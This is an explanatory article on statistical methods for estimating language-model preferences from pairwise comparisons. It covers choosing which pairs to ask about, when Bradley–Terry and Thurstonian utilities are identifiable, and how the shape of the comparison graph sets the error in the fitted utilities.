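# Choosing which pairs to compare when fitting utilities over large sets of outcomes

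## Why do studies compare only some pairs of outcomes?

To measure the preferences of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), researchers show it outcomes two at a time and ask it to choose one. Each outcome is a short text that describes a state of the world or a task. The researchers then fit a number to each outcome, called its utility, so that differences between utilities predict the model's choices. The technique comes from psychology and is about a century old. Asking about every pair is tedious but feasible with twenty outcomes. With several hundred, there are so many pairs that researchers usually ask about a small share of them and use the fitted utilities to predict the other choices.

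### The forced-choice question

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, and the model must reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. Researchers call this format a forced choice because the model cannot declare a tie. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used the same rule with people in the 1920s. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students every pair from a list of 19 criminal offences and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, guessing if they had to.

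Researchers learn little from a single response to a pair, because a language model at ordinary settings picks its words partly at random and may answer A one time and B the next. They therefore present the same pair many times and estimate the probability that the model chooses an outcome from the share of responses that favour it. Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 responses per pair, ten with each outcome listed first. If 15 of the 20 favour the kayak, the estimated probability is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.10.

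The order in which two outcomes are presented can determine the model's answer. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered A, whichever outcome was labelled A. Averaging over the two orders gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering A as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that utilities fitted to order-averaged responses predicted new pairs markedly better across a wide range of models. This is a good reason to average, but it is weaker evidence for their interpretation, because a simple bias towards the letter A would also show most clearly where the model has little preference either way.

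### From probabilities to utilities

The older of the two standard formulas dates from 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the fact that one person judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and concluded that the impression each thing makes must fluctuate. In the Thurstonian model, as researchers now write it, the utility of an outcome x is a normal random variable with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). Each time the pair comes up, both outcomes get a fresh draw and the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, and so

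P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number that studies report as the utility of x is the mean, μ(x).

Thurstone's formula describes a single observer who judges every pair many times. His 266 students each answered once, so he had to treat them as one judge whose answers varied, which he conceded was "a weak point in the argument". A language model that answers the same question twenty times is closer to the observer in the formula.

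The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a single number u and replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)])

Both models follow a scheme that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes, in which the probability of choosing one outcome over another is an S-shaped function of the difference in their utilities. The models differ in which S-shaped function they use. The logistic version is easier to work with by hand because the utility difference is the logarithm of the odds.

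Suppose a language model favours a horse over a kayak in 15 of 20 responses, and the kayak over $10 in 12 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so under Bradley–Terry the horse's utility is ln 3 = 1.10 higher than the kayak's, and the kayak's is ln 1.5 = 0.41 higher than that of the $10. If the utility of the $10 is set to 0, the kayak's is 0.41 and the horse's is 1.50. With the same zero point and the same responses, a Thurstonian model in which every σ equals 1 gives 0.36 for the kayak and 1.31 for the horse. The numbers differ because the two models measure utility in different units.

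Nobody has asked the model to compare the horse with the $10, but the two pairs it has compared are enough to predict the result. Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds for those pairs to get 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. The Thurstonian model also gives 82 per cent. Sparse studies depend on predicting the remaining pairs in this way.

The same pooling affects pairs that researchers did ask about, because each fitted utility also draws on comparisons with other outcomes. In Thurstone's survey, 56 per cent of the students judged homicide more serious than rape when comparing the two directly, yet the fitted scale put rape higher because of how students had compared each with the other offences. Thurstone acknowledged that the discrepancy might be noise.

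All this assumes that a single scale lies behind the choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven models. They asked about every pair among 50 items, in four separate tasks, with four wordings and both orders. Suppose one scale governs the choices, with the same noise for every item. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations of this rule were too large to be explained by sampling noise. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

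No set of utilities can reproduce a loop like that. Failing the broader test is weaker evidence against a single scale, because a Thurstonian model with a separate σ for each outcome can break the rule without producing any loops. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Among the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a loop. A single scale therefore looks like a good approximation for most triples in strong models, and a prediction about an unasked pair is about as good as that approximation.

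### Why the numbers need an origin and a scale

Adding 100 to all three utilities in the example leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because both formulas use only differences. Anyone fitting utilities therefore has to choose an origin. The usual options are to set one outcome's utility to zero, as in the example, or to make all the utilities sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that the zero-sum convention minimises the total variance of the fitted utilities. If one outcome is set to zero instead, any error in placing that outcome carries over into every other utility.

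The utility scale also needs a unit. The Bradley–Terry formula sets one, because each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. In the Thurstonian model, doubling every mean and every standard deviation changes no probability, so the researcher must pick a unit. Thurstone used the spread of one chosen item. Because the origin is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call an outcome with utility 2 "twice as good" as one with utility 1, and a negative utility means only that the outcome is below the chosen zero.

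### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a node for each outcome and an edge between any two outcomes that the model has been asked to compare. An outcome's degree is the number of edges that meet at its node, which is the number of different outcomes it has been compared with. Each pair adds one to the degree of two outcomes, so the average degree is twice the number of pairs divided by the number of outcomes.

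The number of responses per pair does not affect this count. Presenting a pair another twenty times makes one edge more reliable but adds no new edges, and those twenty responses could have gone to pairs the model has never seen. Chawla and colleagues drew on a set of human ratings of 4,030 jokes, in which each joke was compared with exactly 14 others and five people judged each pair. Every joke therefore has degree 14, and the set contains 28,210 pairs and about 141,000 responses. A graph with every possible edge would have had 8.1 million pairs.

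### What it costs to ask about every pair

N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each outcome can be paired with N − 1 others and N(N − 1) counts every pair twice. The total number of responses is the number of pairs times the number of responses per pair. Thurstone's 19 offences made 171 pairs, which a student could work through on paper. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), Thurstone called comparing every pair one of the most laborious procedures in experimental psychology, noted that 20 items already required 190 judgments, and proposed to recover the same proportions from simple rankings.

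Software lets studies compare more pairs, but there is still a limit. For *How AI Systems Think About Education* (March 2026), Autenrieth took 48 teaching principles and wrote three scenarios for each, one that embodied the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. That made 144 scenarios and 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth put every pair to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten times, five in each order, which took 102,960 calls to the model.

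The fitted Thurstonian utilities gave the right winner for 9,554 of the pairs, or 93 per cent. The same pairs were used to fit the utilities, so this figure measures how well one scale summarises the responses, not how well it predicts new ones. The utilities ran from −9.65, for a scenario that presents Western culture as superior, to +6.62, for one that adapts automatically to a visual impairment. A low utility places a scenario far below the others on the list but doesn't show how the model would judge it on its own. Forced choices therefore can't establish Autenrieth's claim that GPT-5.1 "strongly rejects" the scenarios near the bottom.

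The arithmetic for other sizes looks like this:

| Outcomes | Pairs | Responses at 10 per pair | Responses at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 12,250 | 24,500 |
| 144 | 10,296 | 102,960 | 205,920 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 1,247,500 | 2,495,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995,000 | 9,990,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 499,950,000 | 999,900,000 |

Doubling the number of outcomes roughly quadruples the number of responses needed, and ten times as many outcomes require about a hundred times as many responses. For one model and one wording, at ten responses a second, collecting the 2.5 million responses for 500 outcomes would take three days, and collecting the billion responses for 10,000 outcomes would take more than three years. Mazeika and colleagues would have needed about 57 million responses to cover 500 outcomes for all 23 of their models, not counting the repeat measurements they made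 in other languages and phrasings.

Most of that effort would also be redundant. Comparing every pair among 500 outcomes yields 124,750 probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry fit has only 499 free parameters once the origin is fixed, and a Thurstonian fit with a separate σ for each outcome has 998. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats comparing every pair as practical only for small problems, such as a sports league's season. For large problems, statisticians usually assume a sparse graph, in which only some pairs are compared but every outcome is still linked to every other through some chain of pairs.

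A study that doesn't compare every pair must set the number of pairs to compare. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs for their 500 outcomes, 7 per cent of the total, so each outcome appeared in about 36 pairs on average. At 20 responses per pair, this required 179,300 responses per model instead of 2.5 million. The film-preference study *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) is limited to 4,000 responses per run, and its first target is at least 15 for each film.

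The researcher also has to decide which pairs to ask about. Random sampling picks them by chance before any responses are collected, while active selection uses the responses so far to choose the next pairs. The film study switches to active selection after the first phase and matches films whose fitted strengths are close. Mazeika and colleagues also favour close pairs, along with outcomes that have been compared with few others. In Autenrieth's complete data, all ten responses favoured the same scenario for 74 per cent of the pairs, so about three-quarters of the questions in a random sample would have had a one-sided answer. Active selection tries to avoid such questions, but it lets early, noisy responses influence which pairs are compared later.

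## When do partial comparisons determine the utilities at all?

In the earlier example, the kayak was compared with both the horse and the $10, so responses about those two pairs were enough to predict the choice between the horse and the $10. If no chain of compared pairs links two outcomes, the responses can't determine how far apart their utilities are, no matter how many are collected. Even if a chain exists, the best-fitting distance can be infinite, most often when the model chooses consistently.

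### Two groups with no pair between them

Add three outcomes to the example: global poverty declines by 10 per cent, biologists discover a new species in the Amazon, and the US government shuts down. Suppose the model favours the poverty decline over the new species in 18 of 20 responses, and the new species over the shutdown in 16 of 20. Nobody asks about a pair that joins the old three outcomes to the new three. Under Bradley–Terry the utilities are then as follows, where c stands for the utility of the shutdown:

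| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Horse | 1.50 |
| Kayak | 0.41 |
| $10 | 0 |
| Poverty decline | c + 3.58 |
| New species | c + 1.39 |
| Shutdown | c |

Every value of c gives the same probabilities for the four compared pairs, so the responses give no evidence about c. But the probabilities for the nine pairs that cross the groups do depend on c. The model should choose the horse over the new species 99 per cent of the time if c is −5, and less than 1 per cent of the time if c is 5. Repeating the four questions a thousand times would not help determine c. As Bong and Rinaldo (2021) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, no amount of data can settle the ranking of two items from different groups.

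Comparing one pair across the gap is enough to determine c. If the model picks the new species over the horse in 14 of 20 responses, the new species' utility is ln(14/6) = 0.85 higher than the horse's, and c is 0.97.

Fitting software usually returns six utilities even when the comparisons don't determine them. Many programs use gradient ascent, which starts with every utility at zero and improves the fit in small steps. Under Bradley–Terry, each response pushes one outcome up and another in the same group down by the same amount, so each group's average stays at zero. A ridge penalty, which marks down a fit in proportion to the sum of its squared utilities, also sets both averages to zero. Gradient ascent would put the horse at 0.87 and the new species at −0.27, which predicts that the model picks the horse 76 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model picked the horse in 6 of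 20 responses. The prediction depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally good on average, which the program's output doesn't show. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), whose results cover both standard models, requires a connected graph throughout.

### The Zermelo–Ford condition

Studies usually fit utilities by maximum likelihood, which means finding the utilities that make the collected responses most probable. Suppose the model had chosen the new species over the horse in all 20 responses. The probability of those responses is 38 per cent if the utility gap between the two is 3, 87 per cent if it is 5, and 99.9 per cent if it is 10. Widening the gap always improves the fit, and no other response limits it because this is the only pair compared across the two groups. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no finite estimate, even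 though the graph is connected.

Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 showed that a finite estimate exists under Bradley–Terry if and only if, for every way of splitting the outcomes into two groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. (An outcome beats another when the model chooses it in a response.) When this condition holds, the estimate is also unique. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, this is true under any of the usual conventions for fixing the origin.

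*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives a short argument that the condition is necessary. An outcome with utility u has strength e^u, and the probability of choosing it over another outcome is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Suppose every comparison between two groups favored the outcome from the first group. Doubling the strength of every outcome in the first group then leaves the probabilities within each group unchanged and raises the probability of every observed response between the groups. Each further doubling raises the likelihood again, so the likelihood has no maximum. The argument requires only that the choice probability rise with the utility gap, so it also applies to Thurstonian models.

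The condition is often easier to check by drawing an arrow from x to y whenever x has beaten y at least once. It holds exactly when you can get from every outcome to every other by following arrows, a property called strong connectivity. The condition can still hold when a pair is unanimous, as long as a path of arrows leads from the loser back to the winner. For example, if x beat y in all 20 responses, but y beat z in 12 of 20 and z beat x in 5 of 20, then y reaches x through z and all three utilities are finite.

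### Why consistent models break it

If a model always gives the same answer to a given pair and its preferences never form a loop, its choices rank all the outcomes. Wherever that ranking is divided in two, the outcomes in the upper part have won every response against those in the lower part, so the condition fails. This happens even if researchers ask about all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes. The responses give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between their utilities, because those distances are estimated from how often a model's answers to the same pair differ.

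Real models don't always give the same answer to the same comparison, but many are fairly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues report an average confidence of 90.3 per cent for GPT-4o, so on an average pair about nine in ten responses choose the same outcome. If a model chooses one outcome with a probability of 90 per cent, 20 responses will be unanimous 12 per cent of the time. This rises to 36 per cent of the time at a probability of 95 per cent, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent.

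Sparse graphs make this worse, because an outcome compared with few others has few chances to both win and lose. In Autenrieth's complete data for GPT-5.1, 74 per cent of pairs were unanimous over ten responses, so a scenario in a randomly chosen comparison had a 37 per cent chance of winning all ten and the same chance of losing all ten. If each scenario had been compared with only two others, picked at random, at least 27 per cent of the scenarios (0.37² + 0.37²) would have won everything or lost everything, and their utilities would have been infinite. The true figure would be higher, since strong scenarios get more than their share of unanimous wins.

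The undefeated and winless outcomes need not be the best and worst on the list. A mediocre outcome compared only with two poor ones would rank above a superb one that lost a single response to a close rival. Adding partners reduces the problem only gradually. For a model with perfectly consistent preferences, an outcome with 36 random partners is undefeated or winless if it ranks first or last among the 37. The probability of this is 2/37, so about 27 of 500 outcomes would still be undefeated or winless.

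Researchers can make the condition more likely to hold by asking about each pair more often. A connected graph satisfies it whenever each outcome in every compared pair has been chosen over the other at least once. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound showing that the probability of this tends to 1 as responses per pair increase. But this takes many responses where preferences are strong. If one outcome in a pair is chosen 99 per cent of the time, it takes about 460 responses before the chance that they all agree falls to 1 per cent.

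Bong and Rinaldo prove that a finite estimate is likely when the comparisons provide enough Fisher information, a measure of how much the expected responses narrow the estimates. Researchers can check this condition in advance if they are willing to guess the utilities. Under Bradley–Terry, each response contributes p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one outcome in the pair is chosen over the other, so lopsided pairs add very little. For 500 outcomes with every pair asked 20 times, the theorem gives at least a 91 per cent chance of a finite estimate as long as the odds of the best outcome beating the worst are below about 800 to 1. If each outcome is compared with only 36 others in a typical random graph, the limit drops to a little under 40 to 1. A list that contains both a free kayak and a devastating asteroid impact almost certainly exceeds that. A study beyond the limit may still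 get finite estimates, because the condition is only sufficient and this calculation cautiously treats every pair as if it were as lopsided as the most extreme one.

Position bias can make the condition easier to satisfy. When a model always answers A to a close pair, averaging over the two orders gives each outcome ten wins, so the arrows run both ways. If the model does this only because it favours the letter A, and not because it is indifferent between the outcomes, some utilities are finite only because of an artefact.

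### What penalties, priors and early stopping put in place of data

Most programs report finite utilities even when the condition fails. Something other than the responses then sets the distances. The simplest case is a pair of outcomes that meet nobody else, where one has won all 20 responses. Maximum likelihood puts them infinitely far apart. Common remedies give these gaps under Bradley–Terry:

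| Method | Setting | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty of (λ/2) × the sum of squared utilities | λ = 1 | 2.6 |
| | λ = 0.1 | 4.5 |
| | λ = 0.01 | 6.4 |
| Gradient ascent from zero, step size 0.01, stopped early | 100 steps | 3.6 |
| | 1,000 steps | 6.0 |
| | 10,000 steps | 8.3 |
| Extra wins credited to each side | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| | 0.01 | 7.6 |

The responses are the same in all nine rows. The choice hardly affects predictions of which outcome the model prefers, since even the smallest gap implies a probability of 93 per cent, but it greatly affects any claim about how much more the model values one outcome than another.

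A ridge penalty is equivalent to a prior, an assumption about the utilities made before seeing any responses. Penalty λ assumes that the utilities follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ, so λ = 0.1 implies a standard deviation of about 3.2. Statisticians call the resulting fit a maximum a posteriori estimate, and *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) adapts its fitting algorithm to produce one. The prior also sensibly keeps an outcome that went undefeated in two pairs closer to the average than one that went undefeated in forty. It is easy to report, and another researcher can change it and refit.

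Early stopping is harder to defend because the fitted utilities then depend partly on the number of steps and the choice of algorithm. With gradient ascent, taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the gap. Zermelo's algorithm, which Hunter analyses, replaces each outcome's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its comparisons, so an outcome with no wins drops to a strength of zero, a utility of minus infinity, in the first step.

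Crediting both sides with a fraction of a win changes the data directly. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) proposes a change to the win counts that guarantees a unique finite estimate in every case. Shah and colleagues instead confine all utilities to a fixed range. They prove that any guarantee on the error requires some limit, because the worst-case error is unbounded when utilities can be arbitrarily large. This is essentially because nobody can estimate a probability very close to 0 or 1 from a limited number of responses. Bong and Rinaldo object that researchers rarely know what the range should be. The estimate for an undefeated outcome will lie at the edge of whatever range they choose.

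Another option is to leave the infinite gaps in place. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) uses a graph procedure to analyse such data completely, accepting fitted probabilities of 0 and 1 for some pairs. The procedure sorts the outcomes into the largest groups whose members can all reach one another by following arrows. The responses determine distances within each group, but at most an order between groups. For a study of a very consistent model, this may be the most honest way to report the results, though it gives up the single numerical scale that most such studies are meant to produce.

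### How many pairs connect the graph

Connecting N outcomes takes at least N − 1 pairs, or 499 for 500 outcomes. Pairs drawn at random need many more, because some outcomes are drawn repeatedly while others are missed. If outcomes have k partners on average, the probability that a given outcome has none is about e^−k. The expected number of outcomes without a partner falls to one when k reaches ln N, which takes (N/2) ln N pairs, or about 1,550 for 500 outcomes.

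This number of pairs falls in the middle of the transition, so it does not reliably give a connected graph. Erdős and Rényi (1959), in *On random graphs I*, proved that with (N/2) ln N + αN random pairs, the probability of a connected graph tends to exp(−e^−2α) as N grows, which is only 37 per cent at α = 0. For 500 outcomes, the formula gives 95 per cent at about 2,300 pairs and 99 per cent at about 2,700. They also showed that near the threshold, a disconnected graph almost always consists of one large connected part and a few outcomes with no partners. These outcomes are easy to spot, and connecting them takes few extra comparisons.

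An outcome that appears in only one pair is a subtler problem, because its utility is infinite if that pair is unanimous. In *On the Strength of Connectedness of a Random Graph*, Erdős and Rényi extended the result to graphs that stay connected when any single pair is removed. These need a further (N/2) ln ln N pairs to reach the same 37 per cent chance, which brings the total for 500 outcomes to about 2,010. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs, far more than any of these thresholds. If they had drawn every pair at random, the chance of any outcome having no partner would have been negligible.

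Giving every outcome the same number of partners can connect the outcomes with far fewer pairs. A random regular graph of degree d is chosen at random from all the graphs in which each outcome has exactly d partners. Wormald's *Models of random regular graphs* surveys proofs that for any fixed degree of 3 or more, such a graph is almost always connected when N is large. It also stays connected after the removal of any d − 1 outcomes, except with a probability that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. For 500 outcomes, degree 3 takes 750 pairs, less than half the number required to reach the threshold with independent random pairs.

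### Why degree 2 is not enough

The guarantee disappears at degree 2. Each outcome then belongs to exactly two pairs, so a walk that leaves each outcome by the pair it did not arrive through must eventually return to its starting point. A graph of degree 2 is therefore a set of separate cycles, and it is connected only if a single cycle passes through all N outcomes. With 500 outcomes, degree 2 gives 500 pairs, one more than the minimum needed to connect them, but those pairs can still form several separate cycles.

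Wormald finds the probability of a single cycle by dividing two counts. There are N!/(2N) ways to arrange N outcomes in one cycle, because the starting point and the direction make no difference. The number of all graphs of degree 2 is approximately √2 · e^−0.75 · (N/e)^N. Stirling's formula replaces N! with √(2πN) · (N/e)^N, the large factors cancel, and what remains is

P(single cycle) ≈ e^0.75 · √π / (2√N) ≈ 1.876 / √N

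For N = 500, the graph is connected in 8 per cent of cases. In the other 92 per cent, it splits into two or more groups with no comparisons between them.

One way to estimate the number of groups is to build the graph by giving each outcome two loose ends and joining ends at random. When m chains remain, the next end joins the other end of its own chain, closing a cycle, with probability 1/(2m − 1). Prałat and Singh (2024), in *Hopping Forcing Number in Random d-regular Graphs*, sum these probabilities to get about ½ ln N cycles. This construction sometimes pairs an outcome with itself or repeats a pair, which a real study would not do. Adler and Haber (2026), in *The number of cycles in a random 2-factor of a random regular graph*, exclude those cases and find a mean of ½ ln N + γ/2 + ln 2 − ¾, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. For 500 outcomes, the mean is 3.3 cycles. The cycles vary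 widely in size, and on average about a third of the 124,750 possible pairs contain outcomes from different cycles.

A first fit on such a graph has no evidence about that third. If the program starts from zero or uses a ridge penalty, it will give every cycle the same average utility, even if one contains mostly dreadful outcomes and another mostly pleasant ones.

A single cycle doesn't solve the problem either, because it almost never satisfies the Zermelo–Ford condition. Cutting a cycle at two pairs leaves two chains. If both pairs were unanimous and the same chain won both, that chain has never lost to the other, and the fitted gap between them is infinite. To avoid this, all the unanimous wins would have to point the same way round the cycle. At the rate in Autenrieth's data, about 370 of the 500 pairs would be unanimous, so the model's preferences would have to form one large loop.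 The first fit therefore reflects which outcomes beat their neighbours, while the penalty or the stopping rule determines most of the distances between utilities.

This matters in practice because Mazeika and colleagues' procedure starts from a random graph of degree 2 and uses the first fit to help choose the next pairs. Later pairs can join the cycles, so the final utilities may not have this flaw. But starting at degree 3 would add only 250 pairs, less than 3 per cent of their total, and would almost always connect the graph from the start.

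### What a separate variance for each outcome requires

Everything so far concerns one number per outcome. Mazeika and colleagues fit two, a mean and a variance, which leaves 998 free parameters for 500 outcomes. In a Thurstonian model each pair supplies one equation, however often researchers ask about it:

[μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] = Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of choosing x and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. A graph of degree 2 has 500 pairs, so it gives 500 equations for 998 unknowns. Even unlimited responses and a single cycle could not determine them. Degree 3 gives 750 equations, which is still too few. The average degree has to be about 4 before the count comes out right, so a study that starts with fewer pairs would do better to give all outcomes the same variance in its first fit.

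Having enough equations is necessary but not sufficient, because some pairs carry almost no information about variance. Suppose other comparisons have established that y has a mean of 0, z has a mean of 1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the model chooses x over z half the time. Then the mean of x is 1 whatever its standard deviation, so the standard deviation has to be estimated from the comparison of x with y. The model should choose x over y 84 per cent of the time if σ(x) is 0, 76 per cent if it is 1, and 67 per cent if it is 2. With 20 responses the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish a standard deviation of 0 from one of 2.

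If x also wins half its responses against y, no finite σ(x) fits, and its estimate grows without bound. This can happen even when both outcomes in every pair have won some responses, so the Zermelo–Ford condition, which is sufficient for Bradley–Terry, is not sufficient here. An outcome with a confusing description could produce such a record if the model answered A whenever that outcome appeared.

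Unanimous pairs don't reveal much about the variances either, since they show only that the gap between the means is large compared with the spread. The variances have to be estimated mainly from pairs with probabilities well away from both 50 and 100 per cent. A selection rule that favours outcomes with nearly equal utilities, such as Mazeika and colleagues', will estimate the means well but collect fewer of these pairs.

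## How does the shape of the comparison graph affect the error?

If the comparison graph is connected, researchers can place every outcome on one scale, but two connected graphs with the same number of pairs can still give very different errors. Errors add up along a chain of comparisons and partly cancel when several chains link the same two outcomes. Electrical resistances combine by the same rules, so statisticians use the list of compared pairs to calculate the error in the estimated utility difference between any two outcomes, as they would calculate the resistance between two points in a circuit.

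### What one response is worth

Let δ be the utility gap between x and y, and p the probability that the model chooses x. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that favours x makes the log-likelihood rise with δ at a rate of 1 − p, and a response that favours y makes it fall at a rate of p. At the true gap these slopes average zero, and their variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This variance is the Fisher information of the response, so after n responses to a single pair, the fitted gap has a variance of about 1/[n·p(1 − p)].

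In both standard models, p is an S-shaped function F of δ, and for any such F the information is F′(δ)²/[p(1 − p)]. The logistic curve has F′ = p(1 − p), which gives the result above. In a Thurstonian model where every σ equals 1, the information is φ(z)²/[2p(1 − p)], where z = Φ⁻¹(p) and φ is the standard normal density.

| Probability of the likelier choice | Bradley–Terry information | Share of an even pair's | Thurstonian information | Share of an even pair's |
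|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 100% | 0.318 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.188 | 75% | 0.269 | 85% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 36% | 0.171 | 54% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 19% | 0.112 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4% | 0.036 | 11% |

Bradley–Terry and the Thurstonian model use different units for utility, so only the percentages are comparable. Under Bradley–Terry, 25 responses to a pair with a 99 per cent preference for one outcome give as much information about the utility gap as one response to an evenly split pair. Under the Thurstonian model, nine responses are enough, because the normal curve has thinner tails and the odds change faster with the gap.

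### From responses to resistors

Call the total information from a pair its weight, w = n·p(1 − p). In the earlier example, the model favoured the horse over the kayak in 15 of 20 responses and the kayak over the $10 in 12 of 20. The weights are therefore 20 × 0.1875 = 3.75 and 20 × 0.24 = 4.8. The graph Laplacian L arranges these weights in a matrix:

| | Horse | Kayak | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3.75 | −3.75 | 0 |
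| Kayak | −3.75 | 8.55 | −4.80 |
| $10 | 0 | −4.80 | 4.80 |

Each diagonal entry is the total weight of the pairs that include that outcome, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the weight of the pair formed by its row and column outcomes. Every row sums to zero because adding the same constant to all utilities doesn't change any prediction.

The errors follow from L in three steps. Let s be the list of surprises, meaning each outcome's actual number of wins minus its expected number. Near the true utilities, the errors e in the fitted utilities satisfy Le = s. The surprises have covariance L, because each response's variance equals its information. The errors therefore have covariance L⁺LL⁺ = L⁺, where L⁺ is the inverse of L among utilities that sum to zero. For any two outcomes,

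variance of the fitted gap between x and y ≈ L⁺(x,x) + L⁺(y,y) − 2L⁺(x,y)

The right-hand side is also the effective resistance between x and y when each pair is a resistor with resistance 1/w. Effective resistance is the voltage difference needed to push one unit of current in at x and out at y.

Resistances in a chain add up. The resistance is 1/3.75 = 0.27 between the horse and the kayak and 1/4.8 = 0.21 between the kayak and the $10, so the gap of 1.50 between the horse and the $10 has a variance of 0.48 and a standard error of 0.69. For resistors side by side, the weights add instead. Suppose researchers also ask 20 times about the horse and the $10 directly. At the predicted 82 per cent, this pair has a weight of 2.98, and the standard error of its gap falls to 0.44. Adding a comparison never increases the effective resistance between any two outcomes, and here it also reduces the standard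 error of the gap between the horse and the kayak, from 0.52 to 0.42, although nobody has asked about that pair again.

Chen (2023), in *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*, points out that the effective resistance is also the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Chen proves that with enough responses, maximum likelihood comes close to this bound. Changing the fitting method therefore can't reduce the error much when the graph is badly shaped.

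### The same outcomes in different graphs

When every compared pair has a weight of 1, the resistance between two outcomes depends only on the graph's shape. On a path, it is the number of steps between them. On a cycle, the two arcs between them are in parallel, so outcomes s steps apart have a resistance of s(N − s)/N. In a star, where every pair includes one central outcome, the resistance between any two other outcomes is 2. In a complete graph, the direct pair is in parallel with N − 2 two-step routes, so the resistance is 2/N.

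In a large random regular graph of degree d, the resistance between most outcomes x and y is about 2(d − 1)/[d(d − 2)], or slightly more than 2/d. Current leaving x has to pass through the d pairs that include x, which adds about 1/d, and the d pairs that include y add about the same. In between, the current spreads over so many routes that the rest of the graph adds very little.

The table gives the average resistance over all pairs of 500 outcomes. Graphs with more pairs have an advantage when every pair has equal weight, so the last column uses the same 180,000 responses for each graph, spread evenly over its pairs. It gives the root-mean-square standard error of a utility gap, assuming that every pair is evenly matched.

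| Graph on 500 outcomes | Pairs | Average resistance at weight 1 | Standard error with 180,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 499 | 167 | 1.36 |
| Cycle | 500 | 84 | 0.96 |
| Two random clusters of degree 36, one pair between them | 9,001 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| The same clusters, five pairs between them | 9,005 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Star | 499 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Random regular, degree 3 | 750 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
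| Random regular, degree 36 | 9,000 | 0.057 | 0.107 |
| Complete | 124,750 | 0.004 | 0.105 |

The random graph of degree 36 has almost the same error as the complete graph, with only 7 per cent of the pairs. The star also does well for a graph with so few pairs, but only because the table assumes even matches. If the utilities ranged widely, an outcome 10 units from the centre would almost certainly win or lose all of its 361 comparisons, which would make its estimate infinite.

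The shape of the graph has no effect on the average error over the compared pairs. In any connected graph, the weights multiplied by the resistances add up to N − 1 over these pairs, which follows from an identity in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026). With equal weights, the average resistance of a compared pair is N − 1 divided by the number of pairs. For 9,000 pairs that is 0.055, whether the pairs form one random graph or two clusters joined by only a few pairs. Shah and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the average squared error over the compared pairs is of order N divided by the number of responses for every connected graph. A bad shape harms only the predictions for other pairs, so the graph can have a bad shape even when the model fits the collected responses well.

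### A standard error for 500 outcomes

A study about the size of Mazeika and colleagues' would have 500 outcomes, 36 random partners for each, and 20 responses per pair. Han and colleagues prove that, when every compared pair has weight 1, the resistance between two outcomes x and y that were not compared is at least 1/d(x) + 1/d(y) and at most that sum multiplied by 1 + 1/λ₂. Here d is an outcome's degree and λ₂ is the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. A random regular graph of degree 36 typically has a spectral gap of about 24, which puts the resistance between 0.056 and 0.058, consistent with the 0.057 in the table.

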